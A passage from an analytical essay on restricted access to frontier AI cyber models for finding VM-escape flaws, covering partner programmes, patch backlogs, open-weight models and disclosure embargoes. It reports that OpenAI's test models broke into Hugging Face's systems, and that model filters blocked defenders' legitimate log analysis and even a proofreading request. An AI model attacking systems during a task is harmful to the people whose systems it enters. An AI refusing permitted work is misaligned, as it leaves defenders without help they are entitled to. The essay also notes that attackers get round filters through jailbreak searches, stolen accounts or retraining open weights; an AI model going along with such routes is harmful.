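Glasswing's early partners included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft (Quartz, 2026). This was a sensible choice for VM escapes because these companies operate a very large share of the hosts where unrelated customers' VMs run side by side. Smaller operators can also benefit without access if the partners report flaws in shared code such as KVM.

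The confidentiality terms in the original contracts put that benefit at risk. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, argued that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. In May, Anthropic allowed partners to share their findings publicly, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

Independent researchers remain at a disadvantage under Anthropic's rules. Hyunwoo Kim, who reported three KVM escapes in 2026, could apply for Defense Access as an individual but not for the tier that covers exploit development. The rule is understandable, because an AI company can check the staff, devices and legal standing of an organisation more easily than it can vet an individual. But it excludes some of the people most likely to find an escape.

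Access also depends on where defenders are and what they can afford. By June, OpenAI had signed access agreements with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union institutions, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). Defenders elsewhere may find access harder to arrange. To help with costs, OpenAI offers $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page, and Anthropic announced $35 million for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

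The clearest case of a defender being denied help from frontier models came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, as OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged. Before anyone had identified the source, Hugging Face's security team wanted to use a model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried commercial frontier models, but their filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code.

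The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the log within the company. Hugging Face advised defenders to prepare a capable model that they can run themselves before they need one, but it did not present the episode as a reason to abandon filters.

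A cloud provider investigating a suspected escape would face the same difficulty, because it would have to show the model the attacker's exploit and ask what the exploit had done to the host. Daybreak Blue and Defense Access now both cover incident response, but even Anthropic's two-day target for approval would be slow during an intrusion, so operators should apply in advance.

Filters can also flag harmless work. Willison (2026), a software developer, writes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that when he asked Claude Fable 5 to proofread the article, he was moved to a less capable model. He thinks such restrictions may make people less safe, and attributes them partly to the US government's threat of export controls.

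### Whether the time produced fixes

The head start worked for the Firecracker flaw. AWS released a fix on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so operators could protect themselves before most people had access to the model.

The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin provides another encouraging example. Two days before it, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that OpenAI's researchers had found with GPT-5.5. SiliconANGLE reported that contestants then withdrew five of the six Firefox entries. The timing suggests that several of them had been relying on the same flaw, though they may have had other reasons for withdrawing.

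The overall figures are less encouraging. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that just over 9,300 patches had been released by then, about 7% of the number of flaws found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had already said in May that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the main limit on progress.

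More than 33,000 of the flaws were critical or high severity. If all 9,300 patches went to these flaws, and patching continued at the six-month average of about 1,550 a month, the remaining 23,700 would take another 15 months to patch, even if nobody found any more. This estimate is rough because the data come from 33 organisations that may not report every fix. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher. The figures also don't show how many of the flaws affect hypervisors.

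In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic has since answered part of this objection by publishing a list of its disclosed findings and counts of how many the outside firms confirmed, but outsiders still can't check most of the partners' totals.

A slow rate of repair doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic should have released the model to everyone, since attackers could have used it to find and exploit the unpatched flaws. But a longer head start helps only if defenders use it to install fixes before attackers catch up.

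### Whether attackers lack comparable models

In June, Anthropic estimated that models with Mythos-level hacking skills could become more common within six to 12 months, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*. But on 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench while generating about a third as much text.

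OpenAI restricts its model too, so a rival's success does not by itself give attackers access to a capable model. They would have to get past the filters or steal an approved user's account. To make this harder, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for widely applicable ways around the filters. It also requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys.

Open-weight models are a more serious problem for the argument. Anyone can download one, run it without monitoring and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer can't withdraw it. Willison wrote in July that leading Chinese models appeared to have none of the American companies' restrictions on security work. GLM 5.2 had escaped from QEMU by exploiting a known flaw in a teaching device, which is much easier than finding a new flaw in a production system.

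The Chinese company Moonshot tried a different safeguard in October. It removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the model would learn less about hacking.

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If Kimi's skill has similar origins, removing hacking material can take away only part of it, and somebody with the weights could train the model on that material again. The removal probably still slows some attackers.

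The head start is therefore real but short, and it helps most where a few large companies can fix software that many others use. As open-weight models improve, restrictions on commercial models hinder attackers less but still block defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays complaints from researchers who say the limits on Daybreak Blue already put them at a disadvantage to attackers. Each capable open-weight release strengthens the case for admitting more vetted defenders, including individuals.

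### Known attacks

No confirmed case of a criminal or a government using an AI-found VM escape appears to be public as of early December 2026. The known escapes come from tests, contests and research.

This is only weak evidence that such attacks have not happened. A victim might not notice an attack like pwn.ai's on Firecracker, which left the guest running. An intelligence agency would have good reason to keep a working escape secret. Investigators who found an escape might not be able to tell whether a person or a model had discovered the flaw.

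### What to publish, and when

Restricting access to a model does little good if its users are too quick to publish the escapes it finds. But if they wait too long, operators will not know about a danger that others may have discovered.

Embargoes are meant to ensure that a fix is ready by the time attackers learn of a flaw. Carlini and colleagues commit to a limit of 90 days plus 45. QEMU's developers took 12 days longer than that to publish a fix for the flaw used in Calif's escape. But 135 days is a long time if somebody else with a similar model can find the same flaw in a day.

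Embargoes are a particular problem for VM escapes, because operators can sometimes protect themselves before a fix exists, for example by switching off nested virtualization, but only if someone warns them. A warning also helps attackers find the flaw. A short embargo with early notice to large host operators seems a reasonable compromise for flaws that could expose many customers, though it favours the biggest companies.

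A hash commitment, such as the one Carlini and colleagues made for the VMM flaw, gives attackers practically no help and discourages researchers from falsely claiming a discovery after someone else's fix appears. But readers cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious until the researchers release the document behind it. Researchers could also publish many hashes and later release only the documents that turned out to be right, so readers need to know how many are still unreleased. A deadline for releasing each document helps. Under Anthropic's rule, the document on the VMM flaw was due by 20 August 2026 if the company had reported the flaw by the day of its post.

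Researchers can also announce a flaw but withhold the details, as Trail of Bits did with its KVM findings. This makes most sense before a fix is public, when attackers without the details would have to search for the flaw themselves. Once the fix is out, a capable model may need only hours to build an exploit from it, as in Irregular's test. Withholding the details after that mainly hinders people who want to verify the claim or check whether their own systems are exposed. Even before a fix, a vague announcement can help others find the flaw, as Adel Ka's quick rediscovery of PwnEscape suggests.

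Public demonstration code is the most useful to both defenders and attackers. Distributors overlooked the Linux flaw Copy Fail for a week, until a security company published a working attack. Nanos used Kim's ITScape program to test which VMMs were vulnerable and found that one system call filter blocked the attack. But working code also saves attackers effort and lets less skilled people attempt an escape.

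Kim reduced that risk with Januscape by publishing only the program that crashes the host. Operators could test their machines with it, but attackers still had to write the harder part of the exploit. Models make that part easier to write, so withholding it now delays attackers less than it once would have. The public program still helps operators outside the access programmes, because a commercial model may refuse to write even a harmless test for them.
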